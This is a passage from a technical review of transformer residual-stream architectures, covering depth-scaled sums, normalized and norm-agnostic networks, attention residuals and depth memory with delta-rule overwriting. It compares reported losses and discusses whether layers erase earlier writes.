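Extra parameters can't explain this result, because the shared gains make the model slightly smaller. In an ablation on 134-million-parameter models that also normalize each sublayer's output, the complete design lowered the loss by 0.047. Scaling the gains with depth lowered it by 0.037 on its own, and rotating them lowered it by 0.019. Easier optimization may explain much of the improvement. The best learning rate was four to eight times that of the ordinary model, and the loss depended far less on the exact rate.

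### Rescaling the whole sum

Beam is an open-weight model with 52 layers and 501.3 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a depth-scaled residual connection, which divides the sum of the first n sublayer outputs by √n:

xₙ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/√n

The model computes this step by step as

xₙ = √((n − 1)/n) · xₙ₋₁ + √(1/n) · hₙ

The factor on xₙ₋₁ shrinks earlier writes, and the new write is scaled down to match, so all writes count equally, as in an ordinary residual stream. Each write has a weight of 0.5 after 4 sublayers and 0.1 after 100.

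If the writes are independent and equally large, this rule keeps the stream's norm constant. Pre-norm layers normalize their input, which cancels the rescaling, so the model's predictions and the gradients of its weights stay almost exactly the same. Reflection AI uses the rule to stop activations from becoming too large for stable training, and any benefit should come from numerical precision. The rule can't improve the model's memory, because it doesn't change what any layer can read from the stream.

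### Interpolation that fades old content

The approximately normalized transformer of Franke and colleagues does change the relative weights. It moves the stream h part of the way towards a sublayer's output u, which it first scales to length 1:

h ← ν · ((1 − α)h + αu)

Here α is learned, and ν is a factor meant to return the stream to a length of about 1. Suppose h and u both have length 1 and are at right angles, and α is 0.3. The weighted sum then has length √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.76, so ν should be 1/0.76, which gives the old content a weight of 0.92 and the new output a weight of 0.39. The formula printed for ν gives the squared length, 0.58, instead of the inverse of the length.

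An ordinary write 0.43 times as long as the stream would produce the same direction. With a single α, interpolation is therefore ordinary dilution at a learned rate. However, the model learns a separate α for each coordinate, which allows a form of overwriting. Where α is 1, the new value replaces the old one without a separate eraser. But α is the same for every token, so the model cannot use it to clear a value only when the text has made that value useless.

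Franke and colleagues trained models with 32 million to 1 billion parameters. At 0.5 billion, their model reached a given loss about 1.4 times as fast as a baseline that normalizes the queries and keys used to compute attention. Their ablation suggests that much of the advantage over a plainer model has nothing to do with the residual stream:

| 0.5-billion-parameter model | Improvement over a baseline without query-key normalization |
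|---|---|
| Query-key normalization only | 2.1% |
| Normalized transformer with interpolation | 3.0% |
| The same, with limits on weight length instead of fixed lengths | 3.4% |
| Approximately normalized transformer | 3.8% |

Query-key normalization accounts for more than half of the total improvement, though it affects only the attention pattern. The step from 2.1% to 3.0% introduces interpolation but also holds the lengths of the weight vectors constant, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of scaling down old content.

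### Writes that scale with the stream

In the norm-agnostic network of Figliolia and Millidge, each layer's write grows in proportion to the current stream:

R ← ρ(R̄ + αmu)

R̄ is the residual stream scaled to a standard length, and ρ is the factor removed by that scaling. The vector u is the layer's output after the model removes any part parallel to the stream and scales the rest to the same standard length. The learned number α sets the maximum size of a write, and a gate m, between 0 and 1, reduces that size depending on the stream's direction. Each write multiplies the stream's norm by √(1 + α²m²), so the weight of old content relative to new depends only on α and m.

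This removes one obstacle to deletion. In the ordinary models that Figliolia and Millidge trained for comparison, norms varied even among tokens whose streams pointed in similar directions. In the 18-layer model, the 10th percentile was 28% below the average for such a group and the 90th percentile was 30% above it. A fixed eraser tuned to the average would overshoot by 38% at the 10th percentile and leave 23% of the value at the 90th. A norm-agnostic eraser avoids both errors because its write scales with the stream.

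Writing at right angles to the stream doesn't prevent erasure either. If the stream is (3, 4), the write (−3, 2.25) is at right angles to it and produces (0, 6.25). This erases the bracket count in the first coordinate, even though the norm grows from 5 to 6.25. Subtracting the count directly would leave (0, 4), which is the same vector after normalization.

The models compared had 900 million parameters, of which about 150 million were active for each token. They had 18 to 40 layers and trained on 50 billion tokens. The norm-agnostic models had lower training loss at every depth, and the deepest models improved most. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40.

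The ordinary 18-layer model reached norms about 120 times as large as its norm-agnostic counterpart's, but it did not necessarily dilute old content 120 times as much. The norm-agnostic layers turned the stream by about the same angle at every depth, so their norm also grew roughly exponentially, but more slowly. The ordinary models turned their streams less and less as layers were added. Much of their extra norm therefore probably came from writes in the stream's existing direction, which strengthen old content instead of diluting it.

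The lower loss could have several causes, because the two kinds of model also differ in their gates, their output normalization and how the final norm sets the model's confidence. Figliolia and Millidge also argue that a large norm weakens the gradients reaching earlier layers. If so, limiting the norm could help those layers learn, whether or not it changes what information the stream retains.

### Choosing among earlier writes

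*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) keeps earlier writes separate instead of summing them, and gives each sublayer a weighted average:

input = w₀h₀ + w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h₀ is the embedding and the other vectors are earlier sublayer outputs. Each sublayer compares its own learned query with a normalized copy of every earlier vector. A softmax turns the scores into the weights, so this is attention over depth instead of over tokens.

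Suppose one component has written the bracket count as (3, 0) and another has written (0, 4). A later sublayer that doesn't use the count could give these writes weights of 0.01 and 0.99. Its input would then be (0.03, 3.96), which contains almost none of the count. A sublayer after that could give the first write a weight near 1 and read the 3 again.

In an ordinary stream, erasing the count would have removed it for every later layer. Here, each reader can leave out an old write without affecting other readers, and new writes don't take up its space, so the model doesn't need to erase anything to make room. But it has to store more: with 48 layers of two sublayers each, every token ends up with 97 vectors instead of one.

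A single softmax gives all coordinates of a write the same weight, so a sublayer can't read one half of an old write and ignore the other. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, divide the coordinates into blocks, or heads, each with its own weights. They do this by splitting the existing query, which adds no parameters. They compared both versions with an ordinary residual stream and with hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several parallel ones (four in this test) and learn how to mix them. The table gives validation losses:

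| Parameters | Ordinary stream | Hyper-connections | Attention residuals, one head | Attention residuals, several heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.999 | 2.970 | 2.969 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.931 | 2.876 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.807 | 2.759 | 2.754 |

The queries start at zero, so each sublayer begins with an equal average of all earlier writes. That average points in the same direction as the ordinary sum, and normalization removes the difference in length. The models therefore start from the same kind of input as a pre-norm model, so the improvement must come from learning unequal weights. In the trained 1-billion-parameter model, different heads gave more weight to different layers.

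The increase in benefit from 100 million parameters to the larger sizes is less informative because the models trained on different amounts of text. The reported batch sizes imply about 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest models and only 0.66 billion for the larger ones, which is less than one token per parameter at the largest size. Attention residuals may mainly speed up early learning, and longer runs could shrink the difference. On a second collection of web text, the single-head version did worse than the ordinary residual stream at 1 billion parameters, while the multi-head version kept its advantage.

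*Depth Memory* tests similar designs on much more data, with a separately tuned learning rate for each:

| Design | Perplexity, 400 million parameters, 50 billion tokens | Perplexity, 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm stream | 12.73 | 9.48 |
| Attention residuals, every write separate | 12.35 | not trained |
| Attention residuals, writes summed in blocks | 12.12 | 9.26 |
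| Constrained hyper-connections | 12.23 | 9.25 |
| Linear depth memory | 12.08 | 9.15 |

The advantage over the ordinary stream thus persists with longer training. But the 400-million-parameter model that kept every write separate did worse than the one that summed writes in eight blocks, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to require access to each individual write.

Constrained hyper-connections do about as well as attention residuals, even though their mixing step gives the model no additional way to delete old writes. The mixing matrix has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns adds up to approximately 1, so mixing can move an old write from one stream to another but keeps the total across all streams about the same. If a bracket count of 3 is in one stream, for example, mixing might leave 2 there and move 1 to another. A sublayer can still erase the count, as in any transformer.

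### An explicit erase-and-write operation

The linear depth memory in *Depth Memory* keeps the ordinary residual stream x and also has a matrix M for each token. A sublayer reads x + Mq, where q is a query computed from the stream. The model adds the sublayer's output v to the stream as usual and also stores it in M under a key, the unit vector k, so that Mk should be approximately v.

The simplest way to store a value is to add it:

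M ← M + vkᵀ

A delta rule first reads what the memory already holds under that key, then adds only the difference:

M ← M + (v − Mk)kᵀ

Suppose the memory holds a bracket count of 3 under the key (1, 0), so M = (3, 0), and a later sublayer stores an indentation of 2 under the same key. Plain addition gives M = (5, 0), so a reader gets 5, which is neither the count nor the indentation. The delta rule reads the old 3, computes 2 − 3 = −1 and adds it, which gives M = (2, 0). A reader then gets the indentation, and the count is gone. If a later sublayer uses the indentation, the overwrite has freed memory.

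If the later sublayer instead uses the key (0, 1), both rules produce M = (3, 2). The two values are then available under separate keys, so nothing has to be erased.

The main version of linear depth memory uses recursive least squares, which chooses M to fit all the stored values as closely as possible, with a small penalty on large entries. For the counts 3 and 2 under the same key, with equal weights and no forgetting, it minimizes

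(3 − m)² + (2 − m)² + m²

where m is the number stored under that key. The result is m = 5/3, or about 1.67, so the method blends the two values instead of replacing one with the other. A learned forgetting factor can reduce the influence of older values.

*Depth Memory* compares these rules in otherwise similar models, with 400 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens:

| Variant | Change in perplexity from the main version |
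|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm model, no added memory | +0.78 |
| Memory with plain addition | +0.07 |
| Memory with the delta rule | +0.06 |
| Least squares without forgetting | −0.01 |
| Fixed query for each layer | +0.19 |
| Sublayers read only the memory, not the stream | +1.88 |
| Stream keeps only the latest sublayer output | +0.87 |

This is the most direct test of whether explicit deletion helps. Adding a memory that never erases anything provides 0.71 of the 0.78 improvement in perplexity. Using the delta rule to replace old values adds only another 0.01, and turning off the forgetting factor does no harm. Differences this small could easily come from the randomness of training.

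The last two rows suggest that the accumulated stream is worth keeping. Models that bypassed it or replaced it at each layer did worse than an ordinary pre-norm model, despite having the extra memory.

The experiment leaves open whether erasure helps when space is short. The matrix holds eight times as many numbers as the stream, so layers may avoid collisions by using different keys. Every version that keeps the stream also still adds writes to it as usual. To test the 2021 memory-management conjecture more directly, researchers could compare a delta rule with plain addition in a stream of ordinary width.

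### Alternative explanations for lower loss

Extra parameters probably don't explain most of these results. Splitting the query into several heads adds none, and linear depth memory adds only about 1%. Extra working memory is harder to rule out, because the designs that let layers choose among old writes also store more numbers for each token. *Depth Memory* partly controls for this by shrinking its matrix to the size of the streams in constrained hyper-connections. The smaller version still had a lower perplexity, 12.14 compared with 12.23, but it also kept its ordinary stream and some extra data about the stored keys.

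The results above are losses, norms, rotation angles and attention weights, none of which measures erasure. An altered model with a lower loss might still use components that cancel earlier writes, or it might have stopped using them. Researchers could check by computing projection ratios in these models, as Janiak and colleagues did in a four-layer transformer, and by patching the earlier writes to see whether the later ones change.

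Attention residuals would be particularly useful for testing why components in ordinary transformers erase old writes. If they do so mainly to reduce interference, cancellation should become rarer when each layer can leave out the earlier writes it doesn't need. If cancellation remains just as common, it more likely serves to correct predictions or revise earlier estimates.
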